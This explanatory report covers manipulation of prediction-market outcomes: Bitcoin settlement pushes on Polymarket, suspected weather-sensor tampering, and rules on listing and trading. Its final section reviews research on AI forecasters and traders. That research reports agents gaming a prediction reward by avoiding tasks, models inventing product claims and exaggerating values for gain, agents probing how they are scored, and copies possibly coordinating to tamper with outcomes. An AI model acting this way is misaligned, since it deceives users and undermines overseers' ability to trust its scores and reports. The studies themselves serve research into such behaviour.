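The manipulators in these experiments could move prices but could not change the outcomes that the contracts paid on. Evidence of outcome tampering comes mainly from commercial exchanges, where people bet on events and measurements that somebody can influence. The most detailed evidence concerns a Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu conclude that a small group of traders made millions of dollars by moving Bitcoin's price in the last seconds before the contract settled.

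### How a contract holder moves the settlement price

Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes. Until August, Polymarket took both prices from single readings by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Chainlink's price stays very close to the price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, so a trader who moves that price far enough can change which side of the contract wins.

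Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin rises. Ten seconds before the close, Bitcoin is slightly below its opening price and the contracts have a 41% chance of paying. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance, which raises the chance to 65%, and sells it after the close. The expected payout on the contracts rises by $2,400. If the trader loses 0.05% on buying and reselling the Bitcoin, the manipulation costs $850 and the expected gain is $1,550. The manipulation is profitable as long as the trading loss stays below about 0.14%. The probabilities and purchase size are close to figures in the study, while the number of contracts and the trading loss are illustrative.

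Because the contract pays all or nothing, moving Bitcoin's price slightly can be enough to change the payout. In the median window, the price changed by only 0.066% between the open and the close.

The betting market is much smaller than the Bitcoin market that settles it. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. This thirtyfold difference gives less protection than its size suggests, because a manipulator needs to outweigh other orders for only a few seconds and gets most of the money back by reselling the Bitcoin.

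### Who pays for the manipulation

Dai, Jia and Yu build a model in which the manipulator knows nothing about what Bitcoin is worth. The manipulator buys a contract that pays if Bitcoin's price rises, then watches one ordinary order arrive in the Bitcoin market. If that order is a purchase, the price is already high enough for the contract to pay, and the manipulator does nothing. If it is a sale, the manipulator buys Bitcoin just before settlement to push the price back up.

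The market maker selling the Bitcoin cannot tell whether a late purchase comes from a manipulator or from somebody with real information, so it raises its price by less than it would if manipulation were impossible. The more often the manipulator takes part, the less each purchase moves the price, so the manipulator does best by staying out of most windows. In the paper's numerical example, where informed traders place 30% of ordinary orders, the formulas imply that the manipulator enters about 4% of the time.

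Ordinary bettors lose even when no manipulator is present. In this example, a buyer pays 50 cents for the contract, but its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47%. If an early sale lowers the Bitcoin price, a genuine late purchase should bring it back to the starting level. But the market maker suspects that the purchase is manipulation, so the price recovers only part of the way and the contract pays less often.

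By the paper's formulas, about 7% of ordinary bettors' losses in the example become the manipulator's profit. Another 20% covers the cost of the pushes, and the remaining 73% goes to the market maker on the prediction market, who sells contracts for slightly more than they are worth. Bettors therefore lose about 14 times as much as the manipulator gains, so a regulator who looked only at the manipulator's profit would underestimate the harm.

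### What changed when the contract launched

Polymarket launched its five-minute Bitcoin contract in February 2026. Dai, Jia and Yu compared Binance trading during the contract's first 56 days with trading during the 100 days before Polymarket introduced any of its short Bitcoin contracts. They divided each five-minute window into 30 ten-second slices and measured net order flow, the difference between buying and selling, in each slice.

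After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the earlier part of the window, was about 50% higher than in the baseline period. The price also moved about 15% more. About a tenth of the final movement reversed in the next ten seconds, which did not happen in the baseline period. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

The extra trading was concentrated in windows where a push could change the result. In about 6% of windows, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed. Market makers on Polymarket also offered about 64% less depth at the end of these windows than at the end of others, which limited how much they could lose to someone pushing the price.

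To find the windows most likely to contain a push, Dai, Jia and Yu then labeled a window manipulated if net order flow in its last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same window. The label applies to 1,613 of the 16,073 windows with Polymarket trading, and it does not depend on the contract's price or on which side won.

These windows were more common when Bitcoin trading was thin and the same order would move the price further. About 56% fell in the overnight hours, compared with 40% of other windows, and 44% fell on weekends, compared with 27%. When bettors gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time when a large burst of trading went against it.

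The last comparison cannot establish anyone's motive, because a large purchase based on real news would also help the side that was behind. The reversals and the concentration in close contests are better evidence of manipulation, since there is no reason to expect news to arrive mainly when a bet is undecided, or to stop mattering ten seconds later.

### Hedging, luck and the $8.2 million

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Some of those purchases might push the price past the level at which the contracts pay out, without any intention to manipulate it.

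The timing and size of the trades do not fit this explanation. In windows with an upward push, market makers' exposure grew steadily until they had sold about 1,350 contracts net, on which they could lose at most about $1,350. But 215 seconds into the window, total net order flow on Binance was still close to zero. About $1.7 million of net buying then arrived in the last ten seconds, far more than anyone would need to protect against a loss of that size.

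Hedging also doesn't explain why nearly settled bets reversed late. When one side has at least a 90% chance of winning, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of the contract, so market makers have little to hedge. Large orders still arrived against the favourite at these times, and the favourite often then lost.

It is harder to establish who placed the orders and how much they earned. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each account's profit. They classed an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 across them. Only 821 of about 243,000 accounts met both conditions. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, or about $5,100 per window, while market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

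Dai, Jia and Yu acknowledge that a trader could meet these conditions through luck or unrelated information. Any group of traders selected for past wins will have large past profits. A group of lucky traders would probably also have roughly broken even in normal windows, as the 821 wallets did. A stronger test would select the wallets using half of the manipulated windows and then measure their profits in the other half.

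Across 20 combinations of thresholds, the number of wallets ranges from 151 to 2,276 and their profit from $4.1 million to $10.0 million. The result therefore does not depend on the exact thresholds, but it could still be due to luck.

The Binance records do not identify traders, so nobody has matched the wallets to the people who pushed the price. The $8.2 million leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on Binance. If every push needed $1.7 million of Bitcoin, the group's Polymarket winnings would cover a trading loss of up to about 0.30% per push. The order flow is good evidence that people pushed the price, but the profits are weaker evidence of who did it and how much they earned after costs.

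### Longer contracts and averaged prices

A longer contract gives Bitcoin's price more time to move away from where it opened, so a small push is less likely to change the result. In the model, the manipulator pushes only when earlier buying and selling have nearly cancelled out. If informed traders place 30% of ordinary orders, the calculated chance of this is 50% after one order, about 15% after ten and about 1% after fifty.

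Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule and was the most heavily traded of these contracts before the five-minute version was introduced. Late order flow at its closing times rose by only about 7%, which had no detectable effect on the size of price movements, and there was no reversal. Every third five-minute contract closes at the same moment as a fifteen-minute one, and the reversals after these shared closes were larger than after other five-minute closes, as one would expect if a trader could profit on both contracts by moving the price once.

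The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. From 7 August, Polymarket settled the five-minute contract on an average price over 30 seconds instead of a single reading, and from 14 August on an average over 60 seconds. A push that lasts for the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as before.

A manipulator's costs can rise by much more than sixfold. To move the average as far as before, the trader in the earlier example would have to raise Bitcoin's price six times as much in the last ten seconds. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought, the trader must buy six times as much Bitcoin and loses six times as high a percentage on each dollar. The cost rises 36-fold, from $850 to $30,600, while the expected gain on the contracts is still $2,400.

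The table shows how often the side that was behind won in the 79 days before the change and the 79 days after the 60-second average began. A large late push is one that met the study's threshold and favoured the side that was behind.

| Chance of the favourite before the push | Before the change: large late push | Before the change: normal windows | After the change: large late push | After the change: normal windows |
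|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 59% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 49% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because averaging weakens any late burst of trading, whether its cause is manipulation, hedging or news. Traders' behaviour is more informative. Before the change, the late jump in Binance order flow was about 3.3 times as large in close contests as in other windows, and afterwards the difference disappeared. Traders had been placing extra orders when those orders could decide a bet, and they stopped once the orders could no longer do so.

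Dai, Jia and Yu found little evidence that manipulators had adapted by spreading out their trades. Some trading moved to earlier in the final minute, but not especially in close contests.

The same profit rule identifies 921 wallets that gained $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. In the later period, only 323 of these wallets were still active, and the group made $8,000 in windows with equally large late bursts of trading. This drop in gains probably overstates the effect of averaging, because a group chosen for its past winnings would tend to do worse afterwards anyway. The average amount bet per window also fell, from $35,600 to $22,600, and the press coverage may have discouraged some manipulators.

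Even so, the change removed most signs of manipulation, although the contract still paid $1 and closed every five minutes. The same stake can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how much it costs to move the outcome. This fits with manipulators' apparent preference for quiet hours, when Bitcoin's price was easier to move.

### Why sabotage for profit seems rare

Hanson argues that stock traders almost never tamper with outcomes, even though a trader could profit by betting against a company's shares and then burning down its factory. If he is right, a large reward is not enough to cause tampering. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), he reports that investigators found no suspicious trading before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that nobody linked trades to the poisoning of Tylenol capsules in 1982, although the share prices of the companies affected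 fell both times.

The closest case Hanson found in 2006 involved Roger Duronio, who worked at the financial firm PaineWebber. In 2002, Duronio bet $20,000 that the company's share price would fall, then set off malicious code on about 1,000 of its computers. The attack caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall and the authorities soon caught him. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson adds a case from 2010 in which somebody who had bet against a European company poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived and the poisoner was caught.

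Hanson's explanation is that sabotage requires both money and the access to do damage, and one person rarely has both. An investor looking for a saboteur risks exposure each time they approach someone. Share prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so one successful attack may still lose money. An investor would need a series of attacks to be fairly confident of a profit, but a person who can sabotage one company usually cannot sabotage many others.

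He compares this with murder for life insurance, which does happen. A single person can buy the policy, commit the murder and expect a definite payout. He also mentions criminals who bet against a company's shares before stealing its data or attacking it with ransomware. Saboteurs skilled enough to damage a large company can instead demand money from it directly. Extortion carries a greater risk of detection but requires less capital.

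The known cases leave out any saboteur who was never caught. But Hanson's reasons also explain why the Bitcoin contract was so vulnerable. One person can hold the contracts and push the price without recruiting anyone. The payout depends on the price at one moment, so unrelated events have little time to interfere. And there are 288 windows a day, so a manipulator can try often enough for the failed pushes to average out.

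Hanson accepts that tampering is more of a concern for small events. In the 2006 chapter, he gives the example of a market on whether a company project will meet its deadline. Many employees could delay the project, so he suggests limiting each employee's bets to less than they would lose from a delay. A reader of his blog post said that the history of horse poisonings would be a more relevant comparison than attacks on chief executives.

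One person can decide the outcome of many sporting events. Suppose a tennis player has an 80% chance of winning a minor match and would earn $2,000 more by winning it. A fixer who can bet on the opponent in a market as deep as an LMSR with b = $1,243 can make $2,000, enough to replace the player's lost earnings. If the market becomes ten times as deep, the fixer can make about $20,000, but the player's pay for winning stays the same. Players who fear a ban or prosecution will want a larger bribe, so matches with heavy betting, low pay and weak enforcement are the most exposed.

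### Weather sensors and news reports

A bettor who cannot change an event may be able to change the measurement that settles the bet. In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, reported suspected tampering with its temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Polymarket used readings from the airport to settle bets on Paris's highest temperature each day.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes two sudden evening rises in recorded temperature, of 4°C on 6 April and 5°C on 15 April. On the second day, the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Bets for the two days totalled roughly $1.4 million, and each day attracted more than twice the usual amount.

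One trader bet $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader paid about half a cent for each contract that returned $1, which implied a chance of roughly one in 180. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. An analytics firm found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the temperature rise. Euronews (2026) reports that another bettor made almost €30,000 on 6 April by backing temperatures above 21°C when forecasts were around 18°C.

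Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Internet users speculated that somebody had used a hairdryer or a lighter. The April reports do not identify a culprit or establish that either bettor interfered with the sensor.

If somebody did heat the sensor, the cost was tiny compared with the possible winnings. Even the $500 limit that the Iowa Electronic Markets place on each trader would have allowed the $119 bet. The settlement rule also made tampering easier, because a daily maximum depends on one reading. A 5°C rise lasting 12 minutes can set a new maximum, but it would change the day's average temperature by only about 0.04°C.

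On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. The bets no longer relied on a suspect instrument, but they still depended on readings from one site. The possible harm also went beyond bettors' losses. A meteorologist who had reported the anomaly told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the original airport's weather readings for take-offs and landings.

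*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reported in August that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets had grown by 500% in a year and was on course to reach $1.1 billion a year. Under a partnership announced that month, Kalshi uses data from The Weather Company to settle some of these contracts. The article's headline calls such markets "nearly impossible to insider trade", but the Paris case suggests that influencing a thermometer may be much easier than influencing the weather.

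News reports can also settle bets, so changing a report could change who gets paid even though the event itself stays the same. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, according to Insurance Journal. Contracts on which words a politician will say are even more vulnerable to tampering, because the speaker can decide the result with almost no effort.

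In other cases, people fear tampering but have not documented it. People bet more than $1 million on Polymarket about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, including on how many acres would burn. Reynolds (2026), in *Polymarket let users bet on wildfires. Lawmakers warn that could spur arson*, reports that nine Democratic senators later warned US regulators that such bets could encourage people to start fires or obstruct firefighters. Starting a fire is easy, so the main deterrents are conscience and the risk of prison.

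Many of the best-known Polymarket scandals involve suspected insider trading rather than tampering. NPR mentions a trader who made more than $500,000 on bets that included the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and another who seems to have known about President Biden's final pardons in advance. NPR does not accuse either trader of changing the events they bet on. Averaging a settlement price or protecting a sensor would not stop this kind of trading.

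### What exchanges may list and who may trade

The US Commodity Exchange Act requires every contract on a regulated futures exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reaffirmed this rule, Core Principle 3 for these exchanges, for event contracts in 2026. Dai, Jia and Yu argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern that the rule addresses.

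The wording sets no maximum stake. A contract that nobody would bother to manipulate when people bet a few hundred dollars on it may become a target when they bet a million, so checking it once before listing is not enough. An exchange would have to compare the money at stake with the cost of the cheapest way to change the result, and repeat the comparison as the market grows.

Some exchanges already use settlement prices that are harder to manipulate. CME Group's hourly event contracts settle on the average trade price over the last 30 seconds or minute, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index, which US regulators approved in April 2026, settle on prices from the closing auction, which matches many people's orders at once.

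The US listing rule has limited reach. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. Even within the United States, the CFTC has largely left the companies to police their own markets, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

Exchanges also restrict people close to an event. In April 2026, Kalshi banned and fined several political candidates who had bet on themselves. A candidate can lose deliberately by withdrawing, so forbidding such bets guards against tampering as well as insider trading. Kalshi later introduced a system to block campaign staff named in federal election records, and said in July that it had stopped dozens of them. At least one staff member told NPR that they had found a way around the system.

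Polymarket relies more on surveillance. A team of 16 people, led by a former FBI official, receives hundreds of automatic alerts a day. By late October it had investigated dozens of bets on the midterm elections, and a person familiar with the inquiries said it had referred at least two to the CFTC. Among other things, the team looks for a single person opening several accounts and trading through them in quick succession to move a price.

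Even when candidates and their staff are barred from trading, other people can still influence an election through a market. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that these markets can become self-fulfilling, because a candidate who appears to be losing momentum may lose support as a result. A trader with no connection to either campaign could buy contracts on one candidate, raise that candidate's apparent chances and profit if voters or donors respond.

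## AI systems as forecasters and traders: what has been tested

Unlike the people behind these trades, an AI system usually cannot spend its winnings, so it is less clear what raising its stake means. The stake might be the score used to train the system, money or resources that someone gives it while it works, or the profit of whoever runs it. Changing the size of each has a different effect.

### What a stake can mean for an AI system

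Training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If training rewards only accuracy, doubling the reward leaves the best forecast unchanged, as it does for any forecaster who cares only about its score. The size matters when training also rewards something else. Suppose a developer penalises the launch forecaster by b times its squared error, but adds 0.1 times the reported probability because customers prefer optimistic forecasts. The forecast with the highest expected reward is then too high by 0.1/(2b), which is five percentage points at b = 1 and half a point at b = 10. Multiplying both the penalty and the bonus by ten would leave this error unchanged.

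For a trained AI system, a promised payment is only text in a prompt, so its size should matter only if training has made the system respond to payoffs. But giving a system more resources changes what it can do. For example, an agent with more money can move a market price further.

The theory of stakes applies most directly to the operator, the person or company that runs the system and keeps its earnings. The operator chooses the system's instructions, tools and training, so a payment can change how the system behaves even if it has no direct effect on the model. An operator could respond to a larger stake by buying better data, or by telling the system to make money and giving it access to the release schedule.

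### How developers train systems to forecast

Developers train forecasting systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model that read about an event and reported a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A report of 90% received a reward of −0.01 if the event happened and −0.81 if not.

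*AlphaBet* extends this to a system that does its own research. The training set contained 1,028 events from Polymarket, and the system forecast most of them on several dates. On each date it could search and read news published up to then, run calculations, and assign a probability to every possible outcome. On 230 events not seen in training, its average Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Lower is better, and assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would score 0.771. The system gave the highest probability to the correct outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

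Human forecasters need a stake large enough to pay for their research. The *AlphaBet* system loses no points for searching, so even a tiny reward for accuracy favours any search that improves the forecast. If a developer deducted 0.01 points per search to save money, the size of the reward would matter, because a search that lowered the expected squared error by 0.005 would be worthwhile only if b was above 2.

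### Why resolved questions leave no outcome to tamper with

All the events in *AlphaBet*'s training set had already happened. The system forecast them as if they were still in the future, but the training data contained the outcomes. Nothing the system did, including publishing a forecast, could change those outcomes. Training therefore could not reward it for trying to change them, and the honest forecast was the best one under a proper scoring rule.

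A system could still tamper with the measurement, raising its score by finding the answer file, altering the scoring program or reading an article published after the forecast date. *AlphaBet* restricts searches by date, and its proofs assume that no information about the outcome leaks in any other way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a security test had tried to learn how their evaluation was scored. This is evidence that AI systems can target the measurement even when no money is at stake.

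We can also learn little from a system's success on resolved questions about how it would treat open ones, because it can't influence outcomes that are already settled. A system that had learned to make its forecasts come true whenever it could would earn the same rewards on resolved questions as one that had learned to report what the evidence supports.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on events that were still undecided. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day. Once the answers arrived, the researchers scored the forecasts and used them for training. They discarded questions whose answers they could not retrieve in time, an average of about 36% over five days. Accuracy generally improved over eight days.

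People can influence some of the events these models might forecast. One example question was about the highest temperature in Dallas, and a related benchmark covered which words Google would use on an earnings call. The models had only a search tool, so they had little opportunity to affect either outcome. A similar system that could send emails or place trades would have more opportunity.

### How training can cancel the size of a reward

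Both *AlphaBet* and *FutureWorld* use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The standard version then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt.

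Suppose that in four attempts a model puts the chance of an event at 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, which give advantages of about −1.58, −0.04, 0.50 and 1.12. If the developer multiplies every reward by 1,000, the average and standard deviation also grow a thousandfold, so the advantages do not change.

This division can also make forecasts overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in models trained with GRPO to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. Removing the division fixed the problem.

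A formula in *AlphaBet* helps explain why. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80% and the model's reports vary slightly around that figure. If the event happens, the rewards differ little, because all the reports are nearly right. If it does not happen, they differ about four times as much. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two cases equally influential, so training gives too much weight to the more likely outcome. According to the formula, training pushes the reports towards 94% instead of 80%. As the reports rise, this target rises too, until the model reports near-certainty.

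With more than two outcomes, the division can also make a forecast's probabilities more equal or shift probability between outcomes. *AlphaBet* therefore subtracts the average but does not divide. In its tests, dividing worsened the probabilities but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only that could miss the problem.

Division cancels the effect of the total reward's size, but the relative sizes of its parts still affect the advantage. Suppose a system earns an accuracy reward and an unrelated approval reward whose standard deviation is 1 within each group. The table shows how much of the variation in the advantage comes from each reward.

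| Standard deviation of the accuracy reward | Contribution of accuracy to the advantage | Contribution of approval to the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Increasing the accuracy reward makes it dominate training, but further increases then have little additional effect. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the same problem, in which one large reward determines the divisor for all of them, and proposes a divisor less sensitive to the size of each reward. *GDPO* (2026) divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them together. Accuracy and approval would then contribute equally in every row of the table, unless the developer weighted them differently afterwards.

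### Agents that could influence what they predicted

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained small language models on simulated household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and which objects would be visible, and earned a reward for any improvement in accuracy. These rewards could total at most 0.1 points per task. Because the agent chose its own actions, it could influence the observations it was predicting.

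Under standard GRPO, the agents that kept receiving this reward in the household simulation ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, the philosophical puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't hide somewhere nothing happens.

The tiny prediction reward had this effect because of the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group failed the task, they all earned zero for it, so most of the variation in their rewards could come from the prediction reward, and the division magnified that variation to full strength. Wang tried three sizes of prediction reward, the largest ten times the smallest, and the agents completed at most 1% of tasks at each size. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as those trained without a prediction reward.

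Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one comes close to testing a forecaster with both a stake and a way of affecting the event. Its result fits the theory that a lone forecaster gains by making events more predictable. Cutting the stake tenfold gave no protection because the training method cancelled the cut. However, the agents predicted their own surroundings instead of an outside event, their reward was not a proper score for probabilities, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

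### Payments offered in a prompt

Researchers have also tested whether models work harder when offered money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudoku puzzles. Some prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, while others stated that there was no payment. The models averaged 68.6% correct with the promise and 68.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

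The experiment tested only one promised amount, and the models never received any money. It also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which may have left the models little room to respond to the promise by reasoning for longer.

A model might care about something other than money. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. These choices were consistent enough to predict about 94% of the models' other choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

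Blind judges preferred work written for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Work written after a promise to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no cause. The prospect of a harmful consequence can therefore influence a model, even though a preferred reward does not make it try harder.

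### When dishonesty pays

Models respond more strongly when a payoff is part of the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them. Each agent could see its own true value but not the other's. An agent whose true value was 10, facing one that claimed 90, would receive 10 tokens if it was honest and 50 if it also claimed 90.

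Zaman and colleagues set the penalty for a false claim at 0, 80 or 250 points. The 250-point penalty made lying unprofitable in every game, and under it the five models designed to reason before answering almost stopped exaggerating. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, exaggerated less often overall but barely responded to the penalty. The researchers suggest that it was not weighing the penalty against the possible gain from lying.

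This experiment varied the stake directly. The result supports the prediction that a larger penalty discourages misreporting by systems that calculate their payoffs, but the experiment did not involve forecasts or real money. Changing incentives had much less effect in four other settings, where the prompt only emphasised a goal the agent already had.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied sellers who know more than their customers, as mechanics and doctors often do. In the simulations, GPT-5.1 agents diagnosed a customer's problem and then chose a treatment that cost them either 2 or 6 units. A seller who charged 7 units could make 1 by providing the expensive treatment or 5 by providing the cheap one. Customers could not tell whether they had received the right treatment, and the cheap one did not solve serious problems.

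Sellers told to pursue their own interests, and those given no objective, tried to cheat when the rules allowed it. Sellers told to value fairness or the total benefit to everyone rarely cheated. Letting customers recognise sellers who had cheated them before had small and inconsistent effects. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether larger profits led to more fraud.

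Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty to make honesty profitable. AI agents wrote product listings in a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the listings contained invented features, depending on the model, even though the prompt asked for honesty. The marketplace could not check the claims and had only customer complaints as evidence, some of them mistaken.

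Their penalty reduces a seller's reputation, which in turn reduces its sales. If r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and D is its complaint rate, the reduction is

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Sellers are not penalized for complaints up to τ, the rate that even an honest seller would receive, which was about 7.5% in the experiment. The constant c sets the overall size of the penalty, and λ increases it for well-rated sellers because customers are less likely to question their claims. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with a reputation of zero and the same complaint rate.

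Seller agents made many fewer false claims when lying could lower their reputation than when the researchers kept it high regardless. But this depended on a short note, added after a seller's score fell, that told the agent to reconsider what it might have done to cause the loss. Describing the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same reasoning about correcting past claims. The main comparison was between a penalty and no penalty, so it does not show how large the penalty needs to be.

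### Markets of AI traders

In a subsidised market, honest trading pays only if traders can work out what the price means. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 4,076 LMSR markets, each with three AI traders. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, which depended on three yes-or-no facts. Each trader knew some of the facts, and together they knew enough to answer with certainty.

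| Difficulty | When the contract paid | The three facts | What each trader knew | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts were "yes" | All "yes" | One fact | Almost 100% |
| Medium | All three facts were "yes" | Two "yes", one "no" | One fact | Almost 100% |
| Hard | All three facts were "yes" | All "yes" | One fact | 73% |
| Very hard | Exactly two facts were "yes" | All "yes" | Two facts | 50% |

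In the easy market, the first trader sees one "yes" and should move the price to 75%. The second trader can infer that fact from the price, combine it with the "yes" they see themselves, and move the price to 100%. In the very hard market, each trader sees two "yes" facts and thinks the third is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". They can find the answer only by working out what the others would have done if the facts had been different.

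The prices in the table come from models that Galanis tested in January 2026. Stronger models, tested in April, did better in the three easier markets. In the hardest market, they were confidently wrong less often but tended to leave the price near 50%. Developers have released more capable models since then.

Galanis also opened markets at 30%, 50% or 70% to see whether a distorted starting price would persist. The starting price had no detectable effect on average, but it did affect the very hard markets, which fits the theory that traders remove a distortion only if they can recognise it. When the agents could post public comments, they usually revealed less than they had written in their private notes. Telling them to maximise profit over the whole market, instead of in the current round, did not change this.

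Every trader started with £1,000. The liquidity setting was equivalent to b = £100, so three traders who moved the price from 50% to certainty could make £69 between them. Galanis did not vary either amount, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger subsidy would have led the agents to reason more carefully.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put adversarial traders into LMSR markets. Ten agents, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model, traded on which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was correct. Each began with $100, and the liquidity parameter b was 100. An agent that was certain of its answer when the price was 50% spent half its money, enough to move the price to about 70%.

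Some agents were instructed to bet against the truth. The market favoured the correct answer 67.6% of the time when one of the ten agents had these instructions, and 59.6% of the time when nine did. A debate between the agents reached the correct answer 74% of the time with one adversary and 44% with nine. The market's accuracy may have fallen less because agents carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions, so those that bet badly had less influence.

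The researchers then gave the adversaries a rule to stay out when the price was strongly against them. With nine adversaries and one honest agent, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cost of moving an LMSR price deters manipulation. But the researchers imposed the rule, so the result doesn't show whether adversaries would choose to avoid expensive trades. The researchers also kept b at 100 and did not test whether a larger stake would deter more adversaries.

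*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested trading agents on recorded prices from four Kalshi events. A small language model started each event with $1,000 and lost $110.62 in total, while a simple trading formula made $66.68. Recorded markets are useful for measuring trading skill, but they cannot show whether an agent would tamper with an event, because the outcome is already settled, or how quickly other traders would correct a price it had distorted, because those traders cannot respond.

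### Why copies may count as one forecaster

The ten agents in Begin and colleagues' markets were also less independent than ten people would usually be. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that they always made the same mistakes. The researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent forecasters as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more barely helps, and markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with five. Agents built on different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

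Copies can make correlated errors without sharing an interest in the outcome. The simplest way for them to share one is for a single operator to collect all their earnings. Suppose a firm pays 100 copies separately for forecasts of the launch, each with b = $100. One copy would gain $69 by guaranteeing the outcome of a 50% event, but all 100 together would gain $6,931. If tampering costs $5,000, it is profitable for the operator, even though each copy's reward looks too small to motivate it.

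Copies might also act together without an operator directing them. Copies with the same training and similar instructions are likely to make similar choices, so a copy that values the total reward could expect the others to do the same. The experiments on correlated errors did not test this, and copies with different instructions or information might behave differently.

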